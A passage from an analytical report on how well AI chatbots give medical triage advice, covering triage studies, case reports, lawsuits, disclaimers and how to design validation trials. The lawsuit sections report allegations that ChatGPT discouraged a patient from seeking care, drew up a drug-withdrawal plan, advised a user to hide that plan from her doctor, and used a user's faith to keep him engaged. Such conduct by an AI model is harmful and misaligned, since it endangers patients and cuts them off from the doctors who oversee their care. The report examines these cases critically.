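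In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Nadkarni said that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk", appearing more reliably for people at lower risk. The counts in the paper's supplement don't consistently fit that description. The alert banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers to people who had a suicide method in mind, 23 of 96 answers to people with active suicidal thoughts but no method, and 2 of 32 answers to a person with passive thoughts, such as wishing not to wake up. Two scenarios account for nearly all of the banners. The researchers told the journal's reviewers that they had found no systematic relationship between the banner and the severity of the case. "Erratic" seems a better description than "inverted", though erratic alerts are still a serious problem.

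ChatGPT Health's advice can be acceptable even when the banner is missing. Every answer told the 27-year-old to see someone within 24 to 48 hours, one of the two levels of urgency the doctors had accepted as correct. Without the banner, though, he would have had to find the helpline himself.

Weilnhammer and colleagues ran a much broader test of psychiatric triage in March 2026. They tested 15 chatbots on 112 vignettes about problems such as psychosis, eating disorders, drug withdrawal and confusion, as well as suicide risk. They used the models directly, not the finished products that consumers see. Each chatbot read one message per vignette and chose one of four levels. These are the averages across the chatbots:

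| Agreed level of care | Correct | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care or routine follow-up | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| Assessment within a week | 19.6% | 80.4% |
| Assessment within 24 to 48 hours | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Immediate assessment | 94.4% | – |

The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), recommending care within 24 to 48 hours in all 23. These answers often mentioned that the person was getting much worse, but gave the absence of a classic danger sign, such as active suicidal intent or violence, as a reason to wait. The chatbots also reported high confidence in all 23 answers, so a patient or relative would have had no hint that the advice was wrong.

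Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent, and the chatbots told nearly half of the people who could have waited a day or two to seek immediate care. The 50 clinicians who rated the same vignettes agreed with one another only 63% of the time, so the correct level of urgency is partly a matter of opinion. The chatbots missed 8.1% of the cases that at least three-quarters of the clinicians rated as emergencies.

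Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. The researchers found that the chatbots were fairly good at ranking cases by urgency and differed mainly in their cutoffs between urgency levels. When they adjusted each chatbot's cutoffs and applied them to reworded versions of the same cases, accuracy improved without more missed emergencies. If this also works on new cases, much of the over-triage could be avoidable. So far, the newest models have not clearly improved at spotting emergencies. In four pairs of older and newer models, each from the same family, the share of emergencies recognised rose in two pairs, stayed the same in one and fell in one.

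When the chatbots in this study gave a recommendation in their own words, they recognised 96.2% of the emergencies, so free-text answers did not cause the problem they caused in the Macquarie study. The researchers had asked for a single sentence saying how soon the person needed care, which leaves little room for a plan full of conditions. Patients might also get a clear answer by asking first for the main recommendation and its timing.

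Chatbots may do worse in real conversations than the 5.5% suggests. The test messages, written by another language model, averaged about 560 words and contained every fact needed for triage. Few people in a crisis would write anything so complete. Two of the researchers are Microsoft employees and a third is a contractor for the company. Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, was not tested.

### The price of each kind of mistake

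Suppose that 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether they need care. Twenty of them, or 2%, have an emergency. Another 180 need a doctor within two days, 300 can wait longer, and 500 need nothing beyond self-care or an appointment they already have. These shares are invented, but the error rates below come from the two tests:

| What happens | With ChatGPT Health's error rates | With the psychiatric test's error rates |
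|---|---|---|
| People with an emergency who are told to wait | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| People who could wait up to two days but are sent for emergency care | 39 of 180 | 86 of 180 |
| People who need no extra care but are told to get some | 324 of 500 | 269 of 500 |

The two tests used different illnesses, so the table can't show which chatbots are better, but it does show how each pattern of mistakes would affect patients. With the pattern in the right-hand column, chatbots would catch nine more emergencies and send 47 more people for emergency care they don't need. Most people would probably accept about five needless trips for each extra emergency caught.

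Now suppose only two of the 1,000 have an emergency. The right-hand pattern catches about one more emergency, for roughly the same 47 extra trips. Those trips are still worthwhile if missing an emergency is at least 50 times as bad as a needless trip. That may well be true for a heart attack, but it is less obvious for an illness in which a day's delay usually does no harm. A cautious chatbot therefore causes more needless trips per emergency caught when most of its users are well, and many people who ask ChatGPT about health are not ill.

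The burden of a needless trip also varies, from a wasted evening for someone who lives near a free hospital to a large bill for an uninsured American. Weilnhammer and colleagues add that over-triage may erode trust in a chatbot's advice, in which case some users might ignore a warning that is correct.

A count of missed emergencies also doesn't show how serious each miss is. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) tested triage tools on 10,030 cases, using a five-level scale on which level 1 is the most urgent. One tool under-triaged 67.1% of level 1 cases but nearly always put them at level 2. Another put 45.1% of level 1 cases at levels 3 to 5. A patient put at level 2 should still be seen quickly, but a level 1 patient put at level 3 could be left in a waiting room with a life-threatening condition.

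The table has no column for search engines because none of these tests included people using one. The closest evidence is Levine and Mehrotra's survey, in which people's triage decisions were about as accurate after searching the web as before. But that survey counted same-day care as a correct answer for an emergency. Under the same rule, the free answers in the Macquarie study that recommended same-day care would also have been correct, and the 50% under-triage rate would have fallen to almost zero.

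## Documented harm, documented benefit and what cases can prove

A few people have suffered serious harm after taking health advice from ChatGPT, and a medical journal has published one case with laboratory results. Cases like these show how a conversation with a chatbot can go wrong, but not how often it happens or whether the same people would have been safer with a search engine.

### The man who gave up chloride

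*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at an emergency department saying that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no history of physical or mental illness, and at first he said he took no medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and doctors detained him for psychiatric treatment. The paper traces his illness to bromide, a chemical relative of chloride.

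His blood test seemed to show far too much chloride because the laboratory's method registers high levels of bromide as chloride. A direct test found 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the upper end of the normal range. Bromide poisoning, or bromism, was fairly common in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter remedies for insomnia and anxiety contained bromide salts.

As he recovered, the man explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition in college, so he decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks after he left.

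The poisoning is beyond doubt, but ChatGPT's part in it is less certain because the doctors never saw the conversation. They worked out from the dates that he had used either ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. He told them he had read there that bromide can replace chloride, which they say was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. Without the chat log, it is impossible to tell whether ChatGPT correctly answered a chemistry question that did not mention eating bromide, or gave him terrible advice after he described his diet.

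Eichenberger and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what can replace chloride. The answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account more believable, though it is only one reply, and replies depend on what the user has typed before.

The doctors think a medical expert would be very unlikely to suggest sodium bromide to a patient who wanted a salt substitute. That is surely right, but the relevant comparison here is with a search engine. If the man had used one, he could have found a chemistry page with the same fact, or a page on bromism that put him off. The case report also links other recent bromide poisonings to supplements, sedatives and a cough medicine.

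Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, when asked about the case, pointed to the company's terms, which state that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment and that users should not rely on the output as their only source. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* adds that OpenAI said it was training its products to prompt people to seek professional advice. The terms may affect who is liable, but they do little for safety, since hardly anyone reads them before asking a health question.

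### What the lawsuits allege

Reuters' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026) reports that Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 22 July 2026. Winters says he asked GPT-4o about repeated dizzy spells in 2025, and that it advised him to stay at home and limit his movement. When he later asked about tenderness in his groin, it allegedly told him this was probably not dangerous. The next day he was in hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung arteries usually caused by a blood clot. According to the complaint, his doctors thought lack of movement had probably caused it.

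*Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a statement from Winters's lawyers at Tech Justice Law, presents his allegation that ChatGPT wrongly attributed six weeks of serious symptoms to something else. He says that its early replies advised him to consult a professional but later ones stopped doing so. He also says that after his hospital stay, it urged him to skip the rehabilitation programme his doctors had recommended.

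If this account is accurate, the advice could have harmed him by delaying his care and by making a clot more likely. Neither will be easy to prove. Many dizzy people keep still without being told to, and Winters had evidently seen doctors at some point, since he had discussed diagnoses and test results with ChatGPT.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Reuters that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. He said treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies a bigger problem. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. It had already withdrawn an April 2025 update that made the model overly agreeable, but it is unclear whether Winters was using that version when he got the advice.

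The most detailed record is the case of Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with epilepsy who died on 12 February 2026. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) reports that she had taken lamotrigine, a drug that prevents seizures, for several years. When she learned she was losing her job, she feared problems with her memory and speech would make it hard to find another, and she asked ChatGPT to help her reduce the dose. Her family alleges that it drew up a schedule for stopping the drug in about 25 days and later sped it up. They say that when she had seizures and other symptoms, ChatGPT described them as part of her recovery, and that it once advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan.

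Her parents sued in California in October. They argue that designing the schedule amounted to practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

The New York Times found that Wan raised concerns about coming off the drug at least 158 times in her chats. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but usually did not. She averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, according to the investigation as republished in The Straits Times, *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026).

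The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. People can die this way while taking their medicine as prescribed, so this does not prove that the lower dose was to blame. But stopping a drug that prevents seizures makes them more likely, and uncontrolled seizures raise the risk of such a death, so the family's claim that the reduction contributed is plausible. ChatGPT's share of the responsibility is harder to judge, and depends partly on whether she or the chatbot first suggested stopping.

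Sam Nelson's parents sued OpenAI in May 2026. He died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025 after following medical advice from ChatGPT, according to Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*. His parents allege that ChatGPT coached him to take a dangerous combination of substances. OpenAI calls the situation heartbreaking and says the exchanges took place on an earlier version that is no longer available, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*.

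That reply is relevant to whether ChatGPT is safe now, but not to whether it was safe when Nelson used it. OpenAI could give the same reply to almost any lawsuit, because it replaces its models much faster than courts decide cases.

State attorneys general in the US have also made claims about dangerous medical advice. Like the families' claims, these are allegations until a court has tested them.

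### Would a search engine have stopped them?

Pusateri also pointed out that people commonly search the internet, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026). Search might not have been much better for Winters, because looking up a tender groin would probably have brought up strained muscles and hernias as well as blood clots, and he would have had to choose between them.

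Wan would probably have found different advice through a search engine. Web pages about lamotrigine usually warn readers not to stop taking it without talking to a doctor, and that warning would still have been there on her 158th visit. An ordinary web page would not have given her a personal schedule or explained away her new seizures. But search might have exposed her to a similar danger if she had found a forum where other patients described how they came off the drug.

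Most of the accuracy and triage tests graded a single answer, so they would miss harm that builds up over months of conversation. If the allegations are right, ChatGPT gave both Winters and Wan some sensible advice to see a doctor, and a tester who sampled one of those answers would have rated ChatGPT well.

### Stories of rescue

Chatbots have probably saved lives too, given how many people use them and how well they recognise emergencies from a full description. One family say ChatGPT led them to treat a stroke as an emergency. Hours matter in a stroke, so the benefit could have been very large.

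ChatGPT plausibly gave the right advice, since ChatGPT Health always recognised the stroke in the Mount Sinai test. It is much less clear what the family would have done without it. In the test by Schmieding and colleagues, laypeople with no tool recognised about two-thirds of emergencies. If 100 families like this one asked a chatbot and then called an ambulance, all 100 might credit the chatbot, but at that rate about 67 would have called anyway. The number may be lower, because people who stop to ask are probably less sure than average. Some of the rest would have found a page on stroke by searching for a drooping face or slurred speech.

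Harms and rescues also become public in different ways. A harmed patient may find a lawyer, and a doctor may write up an unusual poisoning. A family whose relative recovers has no reason to sue, but the company that makes the chatbot has a strong incentive to publicise their story. We can therefore learn little about the balance of harm and benefit by counting the stories on each side.

Effects such as losing sleep over a harmless symptom or paying for an unneeded scan rarely appear in medical journals. The French poison centres noticed needless worry only because worried people rang them.

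### What the chat logs reveal about the patient

The Wan case also shows how much private information a chatbot account can hold. A search history can reveal that someone looked up an epilepsy drug, but Wan's chats also recorded many months of her fears about her memory, her job and her doctors, in her own words. That record is valuable evidence for her parents, but most people would not want an employer or insurer to read one like it.

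Winters's lawyers claim that OpenAI exploited sensitive information he had given ChatGPT about his religious beliefs to keep him engaged. His suit lists eight causes of action, including privacy violations. Reuters reports one example from the complaint, in which ChatGPT told him, "Even this is under God's watch." Recalling a user's faith could simply be a way to comfort him, so the court will have to decide whether this was exploitation.

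Connecting medical records to ChatGPT may improve its advice, but it puts test results and diagnoses in the same account as the patient's worries. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers doctors, hospitals and insurers, but generally not consumer apps that patients choose to give their records to.

### From single cases to a rate

Calculating a harm rate requires knowing how many people were harmed and how many asked. OpenAI has published only the number who ask, which is more than 40 million a day. If the answers seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, a very low rate chosen only for illustration, that would be 400 people a day, or 146,000 a year.

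This sounds like a strong argument against chatbots until we ask what would have happened if the same 40 million people had used a search engine:

| Harmed after using a chatbot | Harmed if they had used search | Effect of switching to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 400 a day | 800 a day | 400 fewer people harmed |
| 400 a day | 400 a day | No change |
| 400 a day | 200 a day | 200 more people harmed |

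The published cases are compatible with all three rows, because nobody has measured the figures in either column. A randomised trial could in principle measure them, but it would need about 2.4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of one in 100,000 from two in 100,000.

The number of known cases doesn't show how common this harm is, because most of it probably goes unrecognised. The man with bromism at first told doctors that he took nothing, and they learned that he had used ChatGPT only when he was well enough to explain. If he had died, or had been too embarrassed to mention it, his case would have looked like an unexplained poisoning.

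Coincidence creates the opposite problem. About eight in every 1,000 people in the world die each year. At that rate, roughly 880 people in a group of 40 million die each day. ChatGPT's users are probably younger than average, but many of them ask about health because they are ill. Hundreds of people may therefore die within a day of asking it a health question, even if every answer is perfect, so a death soon after a conversation is weak evidence that the advice caused it. The bromide case is much stronger evidence because a blood test identified the poison and the man said why he had taken it.

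### Who is counting

ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, put chatbots at the top of its list of ten health technology hazards for 2026. It chooses topics using incident investigations, reporting databases and its own tests of medical devices, according to *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*. The article gives no count of patients harmed by chatbots.

ECRI's most specific example comes from a test in which it asked a chatbot whether staff could place an electrosurgical return electrode, a pad that carries current away from the patient during surgery, over the shoulder blade. The chatbot wrongly said yes, which could have led to burns. The mistake is serious, but it concerns a task for surgical staff, not patients at home. ECRI tested only general-purpose chatbots and left out ChatGPT Health, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s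 list of health technology hazards for 2026*.

ECRI's *Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026* ranks chatbots four places above misconnected medical tubing, although its entry on chatbots describes advice that could lead to harm and its entry on tubing reports patient deaths. The ranking is better read as a warning about a fast-growing risk than as a measure of deaths.

Counts of AI errors may improve because ECRI (2026) extended its Problem Reporting Network in August 2026 to capture and investigate them, and called for more data. The network takes reports from care providers (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*), so it will count bad advice that a patient follows at home only if a health worker hears about it, suspects the chatbot and files a report.

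Even a complete count of chatbot errors couldn't show whether chatbots are safer than search engines without a similar count for search. Doctors have seen patients misled by web pages for decades but have rarely reported it. If they now start reporting cases in which chatbots mislead patients, chatbots could look more dangerous than search engines simply because those cases are reported more often.

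## Why a chatbot should not replace a consultation without clinical validation

Medical tools are usually tested before patients rely on them. Waiting for reports of harm is a slow way to find out whether a chatbot is safe, especially when hardly anyone collects them. Clinical validation means evidence that a tool is accurate and safe enough, and improves decisions or health, when its intended users use it for its intended purpose. No general-purpose chatbot appears to have been validated in this way for deciding whether a person needs a doctor. Chatbot companies agree that their products should not replace a consultation, but they also invite people to ask many of the questions they would otherwise bring to one.

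### What the developers offer and what they rule out

OpenAI's January launch text, *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), says the product supports medical care without replacing it, and rules out using it for diagnosis or treatment. It suggests using the product to understand test results, get advice on diet and exercise, and prepare for appointments. When the feature became widely available in the US in July, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT can still make mistakes and encouraged people to verify important information and discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider.

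OpenAI's general terms are stricter. They forbid "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. Read literally, this rule might stop the man with the tight chest from asking ChatGPT about his symptoms, but in practice he will get an answer. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Baker Donelson, explains that people can still ask for medical advice and that the policy change was essentially an attempt to limit liability.

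Anthropic's *Usage Policy* similarly requires a qualified person to review a medical recommendation before it reaches someone who might rely on it. Interpreting a person's symptoms for triage counts as a medical recommendation, but general information about how a condition or treatment works is exempt. A clinic that uses Claude to draft advice could easily follow this rule, but a patient alone at home has no qualified person to review the answer.

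Microsoft launched its health product, Copilot Health, in March. In *About Copilot Health*, the company invites people to talk through what their symptoms might mean and what kind of care to look for, but warns that the product is not for diagnosing or treating medical conditions. Choosing what kind of care to look for is triage, and a patient would struggle to distinguish an explanation of what their symptoms might mean from a diagnosis.

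Gross, Hames and colleagues (2026) write in *Introducing Copilot Health* that Microsoft will release new features based on its more advanced medical AI only after "rigorous clinical evaluations". They do not explain what an evaluation would have to show or whether patients would take part, and the promise does not cover features already in use.

Google (2026) tells users not to rely on its services for medical advice unless the terms for a particular service explicitly allow it. These terms cover both Google Search and Google's AI products, so a medical disclaimer is not evidence that a chatbot is riskier than a search engine.

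### Fewer warnings in the answers themselves

Few people read terms of service, so a warning inside the answer is more likely to reach a patient. Sonali Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University found such warnings in 26.3% of answers to medical questions from models released in 2022, but in less than 1% of answers from 2025 models. They counted an answer only if it acknowledged that the model was not qualified to give medical advice, so telling the user to see a doctor was not enough.

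Newer models may differ. In January 2026, Anthropic said it had designed Claude to include disclaimers where relevant, acknowledge uncertainty and direct people to health professionals for personal guidance.

Bringing back the old disclaimers may not make patients safer. "I'm not a doctor" doesn't help a patient with chest tightness decide what to do. They need specific advice, such as "call an ambulance if the tightness lasts more than a few minutes or spreads to your arm". People also learn to ignore a warning that appears under every answer. But an answer with no warning may seem more authoritative than it should. Sharma and colleagues counted disclaimers but did not test whether disclaimers change what people do.

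Disclaimers in a chatbot's terms help the company more than the patient. Bloomberg Government reports that AI developers use them to shift liability to users. Brenda Leong, director of the AI division at the law firm ZwillGen, told the publication that people have some responsibility to understand that the machine is not their doctor. That seems fair when people ignore a clear warning, but less fair when the company has just invited them to ask what their symptoms mean.

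### Four reasons to keep the doctor

Many doctors are happy for patients to use chatbots for some things. Kenny Lin, a doctor who writes for the American Academy of Family Physicians, accepts them for low-stakes tasks such as explaining jargon, suggesting possible causes of symptoms and preparing questions for an appointment. But in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, Lin argues that chatbots must get much better at asking questions before they can diagnose and triage safely. Lin relies partly on the finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. That figure mostly reflects one asthma patient, but the Oxford trial also supports Lin's argument.

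Doctors who spoke to the New York Times about Copilot Health welcomed easier access to health information. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft launches Copilot Health*, they also worried about privacy, and about patients booking appointments because of meaningless patterns in their watch data.

Doctors have an interest in people continuing to need doctors, so their arguments deserve the same scrutiny as the companies' claims.

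A chatbot cannot examine the man, and an examination might change the decision. Nurses on telephone advice lines cannot examine him either, yet health services use these lines to decide who needs to be seen. Without an examination, a chatbot can safely send him to hospital, but it rarely has enough information to safely tell him to stay at home.

The chatbot also does little to follow up. A nurse can ring back in an hour, but if the man stops typing and goes to bed, the chat normally ends. Microsoft says Copilot Health can show a card that offers to continue an earlier conversation, but he would see it only if he opened the app again. This weakness looks fixable, and many consultations also end without follow-up.

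A second argument, that the chatbot lacks the patient's history, was stronger before people could connect their medical records. A chatbot with ten years of records may have more information about a patient than an emergency doctor who has never met him. But most users haven't connected any records, and the records can be wrong. OpenAI warns that a medicine may stay on the medication list after the patient has stopped taking it. The network that supplies records to Copilot Health covers more than 50,000 US healthcare organisations, but Microsoft notes that some are missing. More information doesn't always improve the advice either. ChatGPT Health triaged a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis less well when the message included blood results.

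The third argument concerns responsibility. A doctor who sends home a patient having a heart attack can face a malpractice claim or lose their licence. Google's terms limit its total liability to $200 or the fees a user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater, except where the law forbids such limits or the company was grossly negligent. A patient who used a free product might therefore recover no more than $200.

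Responsibility gives doctors a reason to be careful, but it doesn't always lead to better decisions. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a Brown University experiment in which 652 adults judged a fictional malpractice case about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient's lawyers, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. Doctors who expect juries to react like this may order a needless scan rather than overrule an AI they think is wrong.

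The last and strongest argument is that nobody has shown that patients who rely on a general-purpose chatbot end up healthier, or even that they reach the right care more often. OpenAI's evidence consists largely of reviews by doctors, including HealthBench and extensive testing before the July launch. Rebecca Soskin Hicks, a paediatrician at OpenAI, told reporters that testing the models on connected health records was another rung on the company's "evidence generation ladder", Fierce Healthcare reports. But all of these tests assess what the model writes. In the Oxford trial, the models gave good answers when tested alone, but the people using them did not make good decisions.

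### Patients who have no doctor to replace

The best counterargument is that many people aren't choosing between a chatbot and a doctor. When a reporter asked in July about the Winters lawsuit, which seeks a court order to stop ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators find it safe, OpenAI's Ashley Alexander said that many people lack timely access to good care and already look for health information online. Some doctors also see poor access as a problem. According to GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026), a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* treats the growing use of chatbots as a sign that health systems are failing to provide access.

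A woman who has to wait three weeks for an appointment gains nothing from hearing that a doctor would be better. If a chatbot helps her more than a web page does, taking it away would make her less safe. However, poor access to doctors also makes mistakes more dangerous, because nobody is likely to catch them. Poor access is a good reason to compare chatbots with what such patients would otherwise use, but we can't predict the result from it.

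People without a doctor most need help deciding what is wrong and whether it can wait, which is close to what the companies' disclaimers tell them not to use chatbots for. Alexander emphasised in the same briefing that ChatGPT is not for diagnosis or treatment, but also reported how accurately its models send people to emergency care.

Another reply is that nobody validated search engines before patients started using them. This is true, and the little evidence from before AI summaries is unfavorable, since searching did not improve people's triage decisions in Levine and Mehrotra's survey. It would be unreasonable to demand a perfect record from chatbots while accepting whatever a search engine returns.

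The evidence a chatbot needs depends on what it replaces. For someone who would otherwise search the web, it has to do better than the web, but to replace a consultation it has to do about as well as a trained person who can examine the patient, which is much harder to show. Even when it replaces only a web search, a chatbot should arguably meet a somewhat higher standard than a search engine, because it gives one personal answer that people may treat as advice.

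### How to validate a chatbot

A validation study starts by defining the use and the user, because "answering health questions" is far too broad. The study might cover adults with new chest symptoms who use the free version of one chatbot, in English, to decide whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor or stay at home. A good result would apply to these people and this decision, but it would not show that the same chatbot can safely advise on children's fevers or on stopping an epilepsy drug.

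Researchers then have to choose what to compare it with:

| Comparison group uses | What the trial would answer |
|---|---|
| A search engine | Should people who now search use a chatbot instead? |
| Whatever they normally would | Does offering a chatbot make people safer overall? |
| A telephone nurse line | Could a chatbot take over some of the nurses' work? |
| A consultation | Could a chatbot replace a doctor for this decision? |

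A chatbot could be safer than a search engine but less safe than a consultation. Researchers comparing chatbots with search engines would also have to record whether participants saw an AI summary in their search results.

Cheaper tests should come before any trial in which patients act on a chatbot's advice. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu et al., 2026) describes a sequence that starts with old cases, then runs the model silently alongside real care, and ends with a randomised comparison against routine care. For the old cases, it recommends using consecutive patients, so that the test includes unclear cases as well as textbook ones. The model should be given only what was known at the time, because a later note that doctors gave a clot-dissolving drug, for example, can point it to a diagnosis of stroke.

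McKinney and colleagues also recommend running each case several times, testing one locked version of the model, and planning separate analyses by age, sex, race and ethnicity. An average across these groups could hide poor performance in one of them, as the average in Levine and Mehrotra's survey hid large differences in triage accuracy.

In the silent stage, a nurse line could, with callers' permission, give a chatbot what they said, while callers received only the nurse's advice. Researchers could then check whether the nurse or the chatbot would have sent more of the seriously ill callers to hospital. This would put nobody at risk, but it would probably underrate a chatbot that asks good questions, since the chatbot would have only the answers to the nurse's questions.

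The trial should recruit people with their own symptoms and randomly assign them to the chatbot or the comparison. The main outcome should be how many people needed immediate care and did not seek it in time. Researchers would also count needless emergency visits, complications and deaths. Hospital records are better than surveys for this, because surveys would miss patients in intensive care.

### How many people a trial would need

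Suppose that 2% of the people who ask about their symptoms have an emergency, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that one in ten of those people would wait too long after using a search engine, and one in twenty after using a chatbot. The missed emergencies are then 2 per 1,000 participants with search and 1 per 1,000 with the chatbot. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

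where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 0.002 and 0.001. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The answer is about 23,500 people per group, or 47,000 in total.

The number depends heavily on how common emergencies are among the participants:

| Participants | Missed with search | Missed with chatbot | People per group |
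|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% have an emergency | 0.2 per 1,000 | 0.1 per 1,000 | 235,000 |
| 2% have an emergency | 2 per 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 | 23,500 |
| All have an emergency | 100 per 1,000 | 50 per 1,000 | 430 |

The trial in the last row would be difficult to run because researchers can't know in advance who has an emergency. They could recruit in an emergency department's waiting room, where serious illness is common, but everyone there has already decided to seek care. The trial would miss people who would have taken an antacid and gone to bed. Recruiting people as they type chest symptoms into a phone would include them, but would require a much larger trial.

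With 23,500 people per group, the researchers would expect about 47 missed emergencies in the search group and 23 or 24 in the chatbot group, so the result would depend on about 70 people. If the researchers lost touch with ten of the chatbot users among them because those users had died or were too ill to reply, the chatbot would look much safer than it was.

A trial like this would be expensive, but companies whose products answer tens of millions of health questions a day could afford it. Gross and colleagues put the figure for Microsoft's consumer products alone at more than 50 million.

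Claims about accuracy also need many test cases to support them. A chatbot that missed 1% of emergencies would have about a 5% chance of getting 299 in a row right. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% therefore requires testing about 300 different emergencies without a miss, and more if the chatbot misses any.

### Models that change faster than trials

OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May. A trial of 47,000 people would take far longer than two months, so people would probably be using a newer model by the time the results came out.

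Companies could keep a locked version available for health questions while a trial runs, though patients would miss out on improvements. Alternatively, they could retest in proportion to the change. After every update, they could run a large fixed set of emergency cases several times each, keeping the cases private so that later models can't be trained on them. They would repeat the trial only if the results got worse or the chatbot began to behave differently, for example by asking many more questions. This would not guarantee that the new model is as safe as the old one, but it would catch the more obvious failures.

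Patients also need protection after a chatbot passes its trial. OpenAI already monitors live health conversations for factual errors, but this doesn't show what people did next. A week after a conversation, the company could ask consenting users whether they saw a doctor and what the doctor found, and link some of their answers to hospital records. An outside body could check the results, since a company has little reason to publicise emergencies its chatbot missed.

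### Google's study of visit preparation

A few studies have carried out parts of this procedure. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could help real patients prepare to see a doctor. The study ran in the Google Health app from November 2025 to May 2026. The researchers, all from Google, randomly assigned US adults to an ordinary chatbot or to one of two versions of a visit preparation agent. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent gathered background, explained what might happen at the visit, suggested questions and wrote a summary.

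| Share of conversations | Visit preparation agent | Ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors rated every step as comprehensive | 67.2% | 50.6% |
| Patient felt prepared | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Patient felt confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |

Doctors unaware of the study design also rated medical safety as high for both. The patients had their own upcoming appointments, a big advantage over the actors in most experiments. The use was also narrow, and fairly safe because a doctor would soon see the patient and could correct mistakes.

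Of the 5,960 people randomised, 1,656 started and only 802 had a conversation that was included in the results. The researchers excluded conversations that were empty, were not about health or began outside the intended part of the app. By the published counts, they kept 46% of the agent's conversations but only 37% of the ordinary chatbot's, so the two groups may have become less similar than they were after random assignment.

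The ordinary chatbot may also have been less helpful than the ones people use at home, because it was instructed to avoid medical advice, diagnoses and treatment recommendations, all of which Gemini and ChatGPT often discuss.

Doctors' ratings of a conversation did not noticeably correlate with how patients felt about it, so patient satisfaction would be poor evidence of good preparation in later trials.

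Both groups used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether either chatbot was better than searching the web or writing a list on paper. It excluded people with known mental health disorders, people with sexually transmitted infections and pregnant women. The researchers received follow-up surveys two weeks later for only 95 conversations, 22 of them with the ordinary chatbot. The surveys covered whether the visit had matched expectations and whether the patient had raised the suggested topics, but not whether the doctor had made a better diagnosis.

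### A study that followed people to care

Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of an AI symptom self-assessment platform. They examined how patients' plans changed after using the platform and what care they then received. Patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately.

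This study tracked the care people actually received, which nearly every other study of these tools leaves out. But its result concerns a platform built for assessing symptoms and may not carry over to general-purpose chatbots. In the German experiment by Kopka and colleagues, the symptom checker Ada improved people's decisions, while ChatGPT did not.

People's plans to seek care can also change after an assessment for reasons unrelated to the tool. Someone who planned to see a doctor about a sore throat may no longer need to because it got better. Researchers can tell how much of the change the tool caused only by comparing its users with a similar group who didn't use it.

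Care can also become "more appropriate" without becoming safer. If a tool prevented 100 needless visits but persuaded one person with a heart attack to stay at home, use of services would look more appropriate overall, even though that person might die. The validation trial described above would count such cases separately.

### When a chatbot counts as a medical device

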